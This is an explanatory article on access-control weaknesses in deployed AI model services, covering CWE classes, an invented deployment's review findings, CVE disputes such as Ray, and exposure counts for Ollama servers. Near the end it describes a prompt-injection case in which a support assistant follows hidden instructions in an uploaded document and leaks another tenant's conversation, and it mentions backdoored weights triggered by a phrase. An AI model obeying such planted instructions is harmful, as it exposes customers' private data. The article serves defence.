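# Access control for deployed AI models: weakness classes CWE-284, CWE-862 and CWE-863, and the controls that answer them

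## What access control protects in a deployed model

Access control restricts who can reach a resource in a computer system and what they can do with it. In a deployed AI model, it protects the service and the files that hold the weights. The service consists of the programs that accept requests over a network, run the model and send back its output. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. A customer's program can use the service without touching the files, and a person with a login on the storage system can copy them without sending the service a request. The operator therefore needs checks in both places, because good checks in one do little to protect the other.

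### From the caller to the weights

Few organisations that use a large language model run it themselves. Usually, a provider hosts the model and other people's programs call it over the network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) base their survey of security research, *From Models to Services*, on this arrangement.

The caller's program sends a prompt to an endpoint, a network address at which a program accepts one kind of request. It also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the sender. The gateway is the first program to receive them. It looks up the key, checks whether the key's owner may make this request, and compares the owner's recent usage with a maximum, called the rate limit. If every check succeeds, the gateway passes the prompt on.

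The inference server sits behind the gateway, where it loads the weights and answers requests. It processes prompts from several customers in a batch to reduce the cost of using expensive chips, and it generates each answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The answer returns through the gateway, which counts the tokens and charges for them.

The weights were already in the chips' memory. The server copied them there from a disk or a storage service when the operator started it. So there are at least two copies, one in memory and one in storage, and often more, such as backups, older versions and a local copy on each machine that runs the server.

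The inference server has its own network address. A caller who can reach that address directly bypasses everything the gateway does, and needs no key unless the server makes its own checks.

A server's cache can also leak information between customers. Many servers keep the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt so that later prompts with the same opening run faster, and the difference in speed can reveal what another customer sent. Gu and colleagues, whose audit Zhou and colleagues report, tested 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and found this kind of caching at 8, 7 of which shared the cache across users. The figures are two years old, and the providers may have changed their practice since. A gateway can check every key correctly and still leave this leak open, because both customers are authorized to send their prompts.

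Who has to run the access checks depends on who controls the machines. With a public interface, the provider controls the weights, the server and the gateway. In a private deployment, the weights run in an environment the customer controls or audits, as is common in finance, health care and government. Sometimes a reseller puts its own gateway between the provider and the customer.

### An example deployment

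In the example deployment used here, a company serves one model to two customers, an insurer and a law firm, and runs everything itself. Both customers send requests to the same gateway, and the same inference server answers them. Each is a tenant, a customer whose data the company must keep separate from the other's on a shared service.

Its callers fall into four groups:

- Anonymous callers present no key or other credential.
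- Customers are the people and programs that act for the insurer or for the law firm.
- Support engineers work for the company and look into customers' faults.
- Administrators also work for the company, and run the service.

Each stored conversation, uploaded file, adapter, key and usage log in the deployment belongs to one of the two customers. An adapter is a small file of weights that the server applies on top of the main ones. It holds the result of fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on a customer's own examples. Zhou and colleagues count adapters among the provider's own assets, but under the contract in the example deployment, each adapter belongs to the customer whose examples were used to train it. The main weights belong to the company.

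Callers can ask for twelve operations, and each is worth something to a person who should not have it.

| Operation | What it does | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Answers a prompt | Free computing |
| List models | Gives the names of the available models and adapters | Private data, usually minor |
| Read model details | Gives a model's version, size and settings | Private data, usually minor |
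| Upload a file | Stores a document or a set of training examples | Free storage, and a way to influence later fine-tuning |
| Read a stored conversation | Returns earlier prompts and answers | Private data |
| Start fine-tuning | Trains an adapter on uploaded examples | Free computing, in large amounts |
| Download an adapter | Sends the adapter file to the caller | A lasting copy of part of the model |
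| Load a model | Puts a chosen model into the server's memory | Control of the server |
| Delete a model | Removes a model from the service | Control of the server |
| Change configuration | Alters the server's settings, including its checks | Control of the server |
| Create a key | Issues a new API key | Whatever the new key permits, for as long as it works |
| Read usage logs | Shows who called, when and how much | Private data |

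### What an intruder gains

The least dramatic of these gains is free computing, which someone else pays for. If the server answers anyone, the company pays. If the intruder uses the insurer's key, the insurer pays, because the gateway charges the key's owner for every token, no matter who uses the key. Heavy use also slows the service for uninvolved customers such as the law firm.

The logs of a model service can hold a lot of private data. An analysis of real conversations that Zhou and colleagues cite found that users frequently disclose personal and sensitive information to chatbots. For the insurer this could mean claimants' medical histories, and for the law firm its clients' secrets. Model names and versions seem less sensitive, and a company may well choose to publish them, but an intruder who knows which version is running can pick attacks designed for it.

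Control of the server matters more than access to any single object on it, because a program running there can often read whatever the server reads, including prompts, adapters and weights. Some model files contain code that runs when the server opens them. Zhou and colleagues describe a scan of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. A caller who is allowed to load any model may therefore be able to run any program on the server.

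The company can cancel a stolen key, which ends the free computing, and rebuild a server that an intruder controlled, but it cannot recall a lasting copy of the weight files. It also cannot recall a conversation that someone has read, though a conversation does no further work for its reader. Whoever holds the weight files can usually run the model on other machines, with no gateway, limit or log. None of the twelve operations returns the main weights, so an intruder would have to take them from storage or from a server they already control. Preventing that depends largely on restricting access to the storage.

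An adapter alone is less useful to an attacker because it needs the main model to work, but it may still carry traces of the customer's training examples. Zhou and colleagues judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk of leaking from a model than general pretraining text, because fine-tuning sets are small and repetitive.

### Authentication, authorisation and accountability

The example deployment needs three mechanisms to keep these gains from the wrong people. *CWE-284* lists all three. It is the broadest entry on access control in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware mistakes maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

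Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. A program presents a key, the gateway looks it up, and the record shows that the company issued it to the insurer.

Authorisation decides whether an identified caller may perform a given action on a given resource. For example, if an insurer's program requests a law firm's stored conversation, the server checks who owns the conversation and refuses the request, even though the insurer's key is valid.

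Accountability means tracking what callers did. When a support engineer opens one of the insurer's conversations to investigate a fault, the log records the engineer's name, the conversation and the time, so the insurer can later ask why the engineer opened it.

Each mechanism depends on the one before it. If all the support engineers share one key, the server can still decide what "support" may do, but no one can tell from the log which engineer acted. People often use "access control" and "authorisation" interchangeably, and MITRE thinks the field is unlikely ever to agree on the terms. MITRE itself uses "access control" for the whole set of mechanisms and "authorisation" for the narrower decision about what a user may do. The distinction is useful because it is easy to mistake a valid key for permission to act.

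MITRE also distinguishes two kinds of access control error. In a specification error, the rule is wrong. For example, an administrator gives support engineers the right to delete models, and the server lets them. In an enforcement error, the rule is right but the program does not carry it out. Changing the setting fixes a specification error, but an enforcement error requires a code change, because correct settings have no effect if the server ignores them.

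### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the CWE levels

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a particular flaw that someone can exploit. Suppose an inference server deletes a model for any caller who asks. The missing check in its delete operation is a vulnerability. It is an instance of a weakness that thousands of unrelated products share, which is failing to check permission before acting.

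A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability (OpenSSF, *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*). A record may name the CWE weakness behind the vulnerability.

A deployment like the company's can have access control weaknesses even if a search of the CVE catalogue finds no records for it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, and the organisations that assign CVE numbers may not reject a flaw merely because the product is an AI system. However, they should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults, or assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A CVE record is therefore unlikely to exist if the company's own administrator switches off the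 server's key check, or if an internal tool that the company wrote for its support engineers shows them every customer's files, although CWE covers both weaknesses.

CWE turned 20 in 2026. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, contains 956 weaknesses among 1,477 entries; the remaining entries organise the list. MITRE places each weakness at one of four levels, according to how much the description pins down:

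- A pillar is a theme so general that nothing stands above it. CWE-284, Improper Access Control, is a pillar.
- A class describes a mistake without tying it to a language or technology. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, and CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization, are classes.
- A base adds enough detail to suggest how to find and prevent the mistake. CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key, is the base for programs that fetch a record by an identifier from the caller and never confirm that this caller may have that record. ("Key" here means the identifier, and has nothing to do with API keys.)
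- A variant belongs to a certain type of product. CWE-647, Use of Non-Canonical URL Paths for Authorization Decisions, concerns rules that match one spelling of a web address and miss another spelling of the same address.

The last two both sit beneath CWE-863. MITRE places *CWE-285*, Improper Authorization, between the pillar, CWE-284, and the two classes, CWE-862 and CWE-863. CWE-285 is itself a class and the parent of both. In these names, "missing" means that the developer never attempted the check, "incorrect" means that the developer attempted it and got it wrong, and "improper" covers either.

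In the definitions of the three entries, a "product" is the software or hardware with the mistake in it, and an "actor" is any person or program that deals with it:

- CWE-284: the product fails to restrict an unauthorised actor's access to a resource, or restricts it wrongly.
- CWE-862: the product makes no authorisation check when an actor tries to reach a resource or perform an action.
- CWE-863: the product does make an authorisation check at that point, but does not make it correctly.

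MITRE discourages labeling real vulnerabilities as CWE-284 because the category is too broad to show what went wrong. Choosing a narrower entry takes some care.

The consequences MITRE lists for CWE-862 and CWE-863 closely fit the example deployment. For CWE-862, they include reading and changing other people's data, gaining privileges, and using up a system's resources until it can't serve anyone. CWE-863 adds running unauthorised commands. Both entries also give examples from AI products. In one, a WordPress chatbot plugin had an endpoint that gave out an API key because it didn't check authorisation. In another, users who were not administrators could switch applications on and off on a platform for building language-model applications. In version 5.0, MITRE marks CWE-862 as "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology, as it does for web servers and database servers. The entry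 gives no count to support that mark, so it is better evidence that MITRE's analysts keep finding the mistake in AI products than of how common the mistake is.

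## Telling the weakness classes apart

A CWE number is most useful when it identifies the repair. If the flaw is "missing authorisation", a developer has to add the missing check, whereas if it is "incorrect permission assignment", an administrator has to change a setting. The two flaws can look identical from outside, because in both cases a caller gets something that the server should have refused. Choosing the right number therefore requires finding out which check failed and how.

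### The entries and their parents

Nine entries cover most of the access control flaws that a deployment like the company's could have.

| Entry | Level | Parent | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-284, Improper Access Control | Pillar | None | Any mechanism that restricts access is missing or faulty |
| CWE-287, Improper Authentication | Class | CWE-284 | The program does not properly prove that a caller is who it claims to be |
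| CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function | Base | CWE-287 | The program asks for no proof of identity before an operation that needs it |
| CWE-285, Improper Authorization | Class | CWE-284 | The authorisation check is missing or wrong |
| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | Class | CWE-285 | The program makes no authorisation check |
| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | Class | CWE-285 | The program makes the check incorrectly |
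| CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key | Base | CWE-863 | A caller reaches someone else's record by supplying its identifier |
| CWE-732, Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource | Class | CWE-285 | The permissions on an important resource admit people they should keep out |
| CWE-276, Incorrect Default Permissions | Base | CWE-732 | The installer gives files permissions that are too generous |

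The table's links to and from CWE-285 come from version 5.0 of MITRE's CWE list, and the other links come from the 4.x versions. MITRE made major changes to 1,179 entries in version 5.0, so anyone who puts a CWE number in a CVE record or a contract should check the entry's current wording and include the CWE version with the number.

Version 5.0 also introduced "dimensions", which describe what an entry is about. MITRE gives CWE-862 two dimensions, a behaviour type of authorisation and a fault of "missing". CWE-285 has the same behaviour type, but its fault is "improper". Classifying a flaw likewise means deciding which mechanism failed and how.

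### Questions to ask, in order

Choosing a CWE number starts with writing down who the caller was, what they did, which resource they did it to, and which rule should have stopped them. If no rule should have stopped them, there is no flaw to classify. For example, the contract may allow support engineers to read the insurer's conversations.

Then ask four questions, in the order in which a server should make its checks:

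1. Did the program establish who was calling? If it asked for no credential before an operation that needs one, choose CWE-306. If it asked, and then accepted a credential it should have refused, choose CWE-287 or a narrower entry beneath it.
2. Did the program check whether this caller may do this action to this resource? If it made no such check, choose CWE-862.
3. Did the program make that check correctly? If not, choose CWE-863, or CWE-639 if the caller reached another person's record by supplying its identifier.
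4. Were the permissions themselves right? If the program faithfully applied a bad setting, choose CWE-732, or CWE-276 if the bad setting came with the installation.

If every answer is yes, the access checks worked. The problem may instead be that the caller stole a valid key or requested too much.

The first "no" identifies one fault, but there may be others. If the server deletes a model for anyone who asks, without requiring a key, it has CWE-306. If the company then requires a key but accepts any customer's, the law firm can still delete the model the insurer uses, so the server also has CWE-862. To check for a second fault, a reviewer can imagine the first one repaired and ask whether the same harm could still happen. If it could, the reviewer continues through the questions and records both numbers.

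A CVE record should not list both an entry and its parent, because the parent adds nothing and distorts the statistics. When MITRE compiled its 2025 ranking of weaknesses, it found that the organisation with the most CVE records under review often listed a correct narrow entry together with its broader parent. MITRE deleted the broad labels from that organisation's records because they had affected the data considerably (*2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025).

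MITRE labels each entry Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited for use with real vulnerabilities. The label mostly follows the entry's level. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) recommends a base or variant whenever one fits, a class if none does, and a pillar almost never. CWE-862 and CWE-863 are classes labeled Allowed-with-Review, which means checking the entries beneath them first. In version 5.0, CWE-862 has four children, two of which matter for a web service. CWE-425, Direct Request, covers restricted pages that open for anyone who requests their address. CWE-638, Not Using Complete Mediation, covers programs that check some uses of a resource but not every use. CWE-285 is Discouraged, and MITRE suggests CWE-862, CWE-863 or CWE-732 instead.

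Telling the classes apart usually requires looking at the code and the settings. An outside tester who receives someone else's conversation knows that something failed, but the reply is the same whether the server made no check, made a faulty one, or applied a bad setting. The tester can report the finding immediately and leave the exact CWE number to someone who can read the code.

### Eight findings from the example deployment

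The invented findings below come from a review of the company that serves the insurer and the law firm.

| Finding | What failed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The inference server's own address answers prompts from anyone on the office network, without a key | The server never asks who is calling | CWE-306 |
| The gateway compares only the first few characters of each key | The gateway asks, but accepts wrong keys | CWE-287, or a narrower entry |
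| Any customer's key can change the server's configuration, because the program never looks at the caller's role | There is no permission check | CWE-862 |
| The server lets callers change settings if their own request describes them as administrators | The check relies on the caller's word | CWE-863 |
| The insurer's program can read the law firm's conversations by giving their numbers | The server never compares the owner with the caller | CWE-639 or CWE-862 |
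| An administrator gave every employee's login read access to the main weights | The storage system obeys a bad setting | CWE-732 |
| The server's installer lets every account on the machine change the adapter files, and the company's set-up script repeats the setting | Two parties chose the same bad setting | CWE-276 or CWE-732 |
| The storage log shows that someone copied an adapter to an unknown address, but not which login they used | Unknown | None yet |

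The server that answers prompts without a key has no permission check either, but CWE-306 is enough to classify it. Every customer may run the model, so requiring a valid key stops the unauthorised use. In the configuration finding, the server already identifies the caller, so adding a second password would not help. The server needs a rule that only administrators may change settings, and code that applies the rule.

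The server that trusts the role a caller claims resembles MITRE's example of CWE-863, in which a medical records program reads the user's role from a cookie, a small piece of data that the user's browser stores and sends back. The programmer expected the cookie to exist only after the server had looked up the role, but users control what their browsers send. The flaw is CWE-863 rather than CWE-862 because the program does check the user's role, but relies on a value the user can choose. Looking up the role in the server's own records on each request would fix the flaw.

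CWE-639 differs from that finding, although the caller supplies the deciding value in both. It concerns the identifier of the requested item, such as a conversation number. The caller is entitled to supply that number because the server needs it to find the conversation. The flaw is that the server opens the conversation without checking whose it is.

That makes the conversation finding CWE-639, but there is a reasonable case for CWE-862. The server checked that the insurer's key may read conversations, but not that it may read this particular one. The finding belongs under CWE-863 and its child CWE-639 if that counts as an incomplete check, and under CWE-862 if it counts as a missing one. MITRE's examples do not resolve this. It illustrates CWE-862 with a message board that requires a password and then shows any private message whose number the user supplies, which very nearly fits the definition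 of CWE-639.

In version 4.20, MITRE illustrates CWE-863 with 13 flaws in real products, and nine of those descriptions also appear under CWE-862. One is a gateway whose authorisation settings allow everything by default. A reviewer could say that it has no check, or that it has a check that approves every request. Since MITRE lists the same flaws under both classes, careful reviewers will sometimes disagree about which one applies. CWE-639 is still the better label for the conversation finding, because it is a base-level weakness and specific enough for the developer to know what to compare. A company that chooses CWE-862 instead should do so consistently, or its counts of each weakness will mean little.

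The adapter folder also has two defensible labels, but here it is because two parties made the same mistake. The installer's author shipped a bad default, so a CVE record for the inference server should list CWE-276. The company's script then set the same permissions deliberately, so CWE-732 is more accurate for the company's own list of faults. Both the installer and the script need fixing, because if only the installer is fixed, the script will restore the bad permissions the next time it runs.

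The copied adapter should stay unlabelled for now. A thief may have used a support engineer's login, in which case the storage system acted correctly on the information it had. The storage system may instead have required no login, or the folder's permissions may have been too broad. The folder's settings at the time, and any record of logins from the machine that made the copy, would narrow the possibilities. Labelling it CWE-284 would make the finding look classified when nobody knows what happened. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds information to CVE records, marks such cases "NVD-CWE-noinfo", which MITRE explains as meaning there was not enough information to decide.

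### Why CWE-284 says too little

All seven classified findings fit CWE-284, but each needs a different repair. A developer who receives seven tickets marked "improper access control" has to redo the investigation for each, and a manager who counts them cannot tell whether the company needs better code or better settings. MITRE's advice against using the entry is therefore practical. MITRE allows rare exceptions for pillars when a weakness is unusual or little researched, but ordinary missing checks on a web service don't qualify.

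The CWE-284 entry distinguishes specification errors from enforcement errors, a distinction the narrower entries do not always make clear. An error is one of specification if the rules, as written, would have allowed the caller, and one of enforcement if they would have refused. The rules allow the employee to read the main weights, so the setting is at fault. They would have refused the caller who claims to be an administrator, so the fault is in the server's code.

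Who can act right away depends on where the fault is. If the permissions on the model's weights are wrong, the company's own administrator can correct them in minutes. If the fault is in the code of a server from an outside supplier, the company may have to wait for new code, and until then it can only block the operation or keep callers away from the server.

The division between specification and enforcement errors does not match the division between customers and suppliers. MITRE points out that the program itself may specify the wrong permissions, as the installer does with the adapter folder. It also counts some administrators' slips as enforcement errors. In one of its examples, an access control list (a list of who may do what to a resource) contains a syntax error. If the program accepts the list and ends up with insecure settings, the fault is the program's, because it did not carry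 out the policy the administrator intended. A better program would reject the list and report the error.

### Requests without limit

Suppose a bug makes the insurer's program send the same prompt thousands of times a minute. Its key is valid, the insurer is allowed to run the model, and the permissions match the contract. The answer to every question in the procedure is yes, but the law firm's requests still become very slow.

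Missing limits on use are a weakness, but not one of access control. CWE-770, Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling, fits if the server commits memory or computing time without a ceiling. CWE-799, Improper Control of Interaction Frequency, fits if the server does not limit how often a caller may act. MITRE lists neither as a direct child of CWE-284 in version 4.16. In the 4.x versions, CWE-770 descends from a pillar about managing resources (CWE-664), and CWE-799 from a pillar about a program's flow of control (CWE-691).

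A missing permission check can also exhaust a server, so the symptom can mislead. If customers can start fine-tuning jobs that should be reserved for administrators, the jobs may use up the chips, and the cause is CWE-862. Refusing those callers solves the problem. Refusing the insurer would stop it from doing what it pays for, so the company needs a limit instead.

A review organised around CWE-284 and its descendants can therefore miss unlimited use entirely. Whoever plans the review has to add a check for it.

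### The 2025 Top 25

Each year MITRE ranks the 25 software weaknesses it considers most dangerous. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the 2025 edition on 11 December 2025 in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). That edition is the latest, as MITRE's news page listed no 2026 edition in late November 2026. Five of the 25 are access control weaknesses: CWE-862 (4th), CWE-863 (17th), CWE-284 (19th), CWE-306 (21st) and CWE-639 (24th).

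The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records for vulnerabilities published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. For each weakness, MITRE counts the records that name it and averages the severity of those vulnerabilities on a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It rescales both figures to run from 0, for the lowest value in the data, to 1, for the highest, and multiplies them:

Score = frequency × severity × 100

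A weakness whose count is 25 per cent of the way up its range and whose severity is 60 per cent of the way up its range scores 0.25 × 0.6 × 100, or 15. Because the formula multiplies the two values, a weakness has to be both common and severe to rank high.

The counts depend on how accurately the records were labelled. MITRE picked out 9,468 records, about 24 per cent of the total, whose labels looked too broad or possibly wrong. It asked the 281 organisations that had published them, which are closest to the products, to check the labels. It received answers for 2,459 records, and its own team reviewed only some of the rest. MITRE also ran the doubtful records through a language model that suggested narrower entries, though the reviewers did not always accept the suggestions.

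CWE-284 is on the list because MITRE changed its method in 2025. In earlier years, MITRE mapped labels to the 130 weaknesses in a simplified list, View-1003. It counted a label outside View-1003 towards the nearest ancestor in that view, and left the label out if it had no such ancestor. CWE-284 does not appear to be in View-1003, and as a pillar it has nothing above it, so the old method would have dropped every CWE-284 label. In 2025 MITRE used the labels as the organisations had supplied them, and the count included 508 labels for a single pillar, which can only be CWE-284.

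CWE-284's 19th place shows that organisations still use a label MITRE discourages, but it is not evidence that access control got worse. MITRE reports 1,535 labels for the three discouraged entries on the list, and CWE-284 accounts for about a third of them. Discouraged entries received 5.4 per cent of all labels on the 2025 list, down from 10.2 per cent in 2024. MITRE finds some improvement even when it applies the old method to the new data.

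The change moved other access control entries in the opposite direction. CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, another child of CWE-284, had 219 records under the new method. It would have had 633 if MITRE had still added the records of its children, and MITRE thinks the higher count would probably have kept it in the Top 25.

The rise of CWE-862 is harder to attribute to the change in method. It moved up five places from 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. It was already on the simplified list, so the old method would have counted all its records and added those of any children not on the list. Dropping the conversion could only have reduced its count, yet it still rose in the ranking. That makes a real increase in reported flaws more plausible, but doesn't prove one. Publishers supplied a weakness label for 67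 per cent of records in the 2025 data, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, and MITRE warns that organisations that publish many records may label them in their own way, though it did not compare their labelling practices.

Part of the apparent surge in faulty authorisation checks (CWE-863) comes from changes in how flaws are labelled. In GitHub's reviewed advisories on open-source packages for 2025, CWE-863 climbed nine places to third, mainly because of a change in CWE classification, according to @IT's *もう「CVSSで重大→修正急務」は限界 「即対応」脆弱性を9割減らすGitHub推奨の優先順位付け基準* (2026). The number of advisories with no CWE label fell from 452 to 65 in the same year.

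Together, the figures support putting authorisation near the top of any review. They are much weaker evidence for ranking the classes within the family, because the same flaw could often be classified as CWE-862, CWE-863 or CWE-639. They also cover all kinds of software, so they do not show how common these flaws are in AI products.

### The catalogue's view of AI products

MITRE has a separate list for AI. CWE-1448, Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products, arrived with version 4.20 in April 2026. It is a view, a selection of entries for a particular purpose, so nobody should use its number to label a flaw. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* contains 17 weaknesses, out of the 944 then in the catalogue, in two parts:

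- CWE-1446 holds four weaknesses specific to AI. They are poor handling of inputs altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039), failure to check a generative model's output (CWE-1426), prompts that let a model confuse a user's text with the developer's instructions (CWE-1427), and unsafe settings for how a model generates output (CWE-1434).
- CWE-1447 holds general software weaknesses that often appear in AI products, such as running untrusted code from a data file. Three of the four AI-specific entries appear here as well.

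The CWE-1447 view includes CWE-862 and CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges. MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name for CWE-250, and many people use that term when an AI system can do more than its task requires. In version 4.20, the view did not include CWE-284, CWE-863, CWE-306 or CWE-639.

MITRE renamed these "categories" to "groupings" in version 5.0 because people confused categories with classes. It kept CWE-862 in the grouping, and its announcement of that version mentions no additions to the AI view.

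A weakness class's absence from MITRE's view is a poor guide to whether it occurs in AI products. MITRE's examples for CWE-863 include a collaboration platform on which an attacker could reach an AI bot by using a plugin to set a critical property. The view is meant to cover common weaknesses as well as AI-specific ones, but MITRE publishes no counts that would show what cutoff it used for inclusion. It also expects to update the view frequently.

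MITRE recommends the view to customers as a way of asking suppliers to meet minimum expectations for secure code. A customer who used it as a checklist on the example deployment would ask about the configuration change, and perhaps about the conversations if the reviewer had called that flaw CWE-862. The customer would not ask about the inference server that needs no key, the gateway that accepts wrong keys, the self-declared administrators or either storage finding. The view is a reasonable place to start on AI-specific weaknesses, but the procedure above covers more for access control.

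### Whether a model can have a CVE record

A missing permission check is a flaw in a program, and a CVE record can name the program and the version that fixes it. It is less clear what the record should name when the fault seems to lie in a model's weights. NVIDIA, which makes chips and also publishes models, has argued that CVE records should locate flaws in the frameworks (the software libraries that load and run models) and applications around a model, not in the model itself.

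There is a good practical argument for assigning CVE records to applications rather than to the models they use. A CVE record is useful because someone can act on it, usually by installing a repaired version. If a model sometimes follows hostile instructions hidden in a document, there is no single faulty line to correct. Further training may make the behaviour rarer without ruling it out, and other models probably share it, so separate records for each would be of little use to users. The application's developer, however, can limit what the model can reach and ship that change as an update.

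The argument is weaker when someone has tampered with a particular model. If an attacker trains weights to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears and then publishes them, every application that loads the file inherits the problem, even if the application itself has no flaw. Developers need to know which file to remove, and they would learn that from a public record naming it.

The CVE Program's rules do not allow refusal just because a product uses AI, but they still require the flaw to count as a vulnerability. They do not settle the dispute over when unwanted behaviour is a flaw in a model and when it is simply how such models work.

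In its notes on the AI view, MITRE says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities turn out to result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, which supports looking at the application first. But MITRE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data, so learned behaviour is not excluded just because nobody wrote it as code. MITRE also says that, as of version 4.20, it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, because much of the latest research has focused on the attacks.

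The classes become hard to tell apart once a model can act. Suppose the company gives its support engineers an assistant, built on the same model, that can open any stored conversation. The insurer uploads a document containing hidden instructions, an engineer asks the assistant to summarise it, and the assistant includes part of the law firm's conversation in a reply that goes to the insurer. Most people would call this prompt injection, which is the name of the attack. The weaknesses behind it could include CWE-1427, because the model treated text in the document as instructions, and CWE-250, because the assistant could open far more than the task required. If the program that fetches conversations never checked whether the task was authorised to access the law firm's data, CWE-862 applies too.

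NVIDIA's position is more useful for access control. The company can't guarantee that the model will ignore every hidden instruction, but it can make the program that fetches conversations block the law firm's data during work for the insurer, whatever request the model sends.

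## Authenticating callers

The review of the example deployment found an inference server that answered prompts from anyone on the office network. This flaw is CWE-306, missing authentication. It isn't always the installer's oversight, because several popular inference servers don't authenticate callers by default. Their developers expect something else to restrict access.

### Servers built for a trusted network

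A server listens for requests on one or more of its machine's network addresses. If it listens only on the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect, so it hardly needs a key if the machine has one user.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports that Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware, by default accepts only local connections and requires no credential. The documented way to share a model with colleagues is to set the variable OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen on every address the machine has. The server still requires no credential, so anyone who can reach the machine can use the model. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, that includes anyone on the internet.

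*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Ollama as open to the public by default. Hammouchi and Lenzini's account seems more likely, because nobody would need to change the setting if the server already listened on every network interface. Hou and colleagues' own explanation also fits that account. They say developers assume that a service on the local machine is safe, and then a container (which runs a program in its own isolated environment) or a port-forwarding rule connects it to a wider network without anyone deciding to publish it. They also found that frameworks that offer authentication often leave it off by default or document it poorly.

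This design leaves the boundary to the operator, who can remove it with one wrong setting. The design also makes other flaws more dangerous. Hammouchi and Lenzini give the example of CVE-2024-37032, a flaw in how Ollama handled file paths. Attackers could exploit it remotely and gain full control of the machine because the network setting let them reach the server.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is a framework for running Python programs, including model servers, across many machines, which together form a cluster. Developers send jobs to the cluster, which runs whatever code the jobs contain. Before version 2.52, Ray had no built-in way to verify who had sent a job.

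Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found in August 2023 that anyone who could reach the job interface could run code on the cluster. Attackers began exploiting this the next month, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. The CVE record appeared on 28 November 2023, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied two days later in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that because Ray exists to run arbitrary code, anyone who can send the cluster a request can already make it run anything. The security boundary therefore has to lie outside the cluster, and the operator has to keep untrusted machines away. For this reason, Anyscale considered the lack of authentication neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It had also left authentication out because it feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect to secure their networks. But it accepted that reasonable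 people could disagree, and promised to add authentication as a second layer.

Anyscale is right that a key does not make an exposed cluster safe, but its argument depends on every operator securing the network boundary correctly. Some did not, and attackers exploited exposed clusters in a campaign that security researchers named ShadowRay. A cluster with both a closed network and a key can remain protected if either one is misconfigured.

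NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still marks the flaw as disputed and repeats the vendor's position. The copy in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, did the same when it last changed on 24 October 2026 (*CVE-2023-48022*, 2023). In November 2025 VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, published a new record for Ray 2.52.0, which offered authentication but left it off by default. The record was rejected in less than a week because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the flaw was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and the record conflicted with the older one.

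The first of these reasons is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's rule that an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, and suggests that a vendor's statement of where its boundary lies can outweigh that rule. An operator who searches NVD may never learn of the episode, because the database omits rejected records from its results by default.

The older record's weakness label is misleading too. NVD lists it under CWE-918, Server-Side Request Forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. A job interface that requires no credential belongs under CWE-306, but a search for that label alone will miss Ray. Early reports may have mixed up two flaws. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* attached request forgery to CVE-2023-48022 and missing authentication to CVE-2023-48023, but NVD's *CVE-2023-48023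 Detail* describes the latter as the request forgery.

Ray's developers have since largely accepted their critics' position. Version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026, turns on authentication by default for local clusters, and the developers plan to extend this to all clusters in version 2.61. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 2.60.1, so the wider change appears not to have been released yet. Operators of remote clusters on versions before 2.61 still have to turn on authentication themselves.

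### How many servers answer strangers

Hou and colleagues measured how common open servers are. They listed recognisable features of 15 frameworks, such as the usual port number or the title of the opening page, and searched for them in FOFA, an index of services on the internet. As of 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, 155,423 of them running Ollama. They then took 158 endpoints from the frameworks' documentation and sent requests without credentials to a sample of each framework's services. The samples were large enough for a 5 per cent margin of error at 95 per cent confidence.

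The share of sampled services that responded to callers without credentials varied widely by framework. It was 309 of 384, or 80 per cent, for Ollama and 29 of 36 for Llamafile, which packs a model and its server into one file. It was only 10 of 362 for vLLM, a fast inference server, and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often put in front of Ollama. The figure of 320,102 therefore counts reachable services, many of which may refuse callers without credentials. If the Ollama sample was representative, roughly 125,000 Ollama services responded to such callers.

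For Ollama, the study gives a result for each endpoint:

| Operation | Responses out of 384 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List the stored models | 289 | 75.3% |
| Fetch a model from a registry | 256 | 66.7% |
| Generate text (same figure for chat) | 220 | 57.3% |
| Send a model to a registry | 208 | 54.2% |
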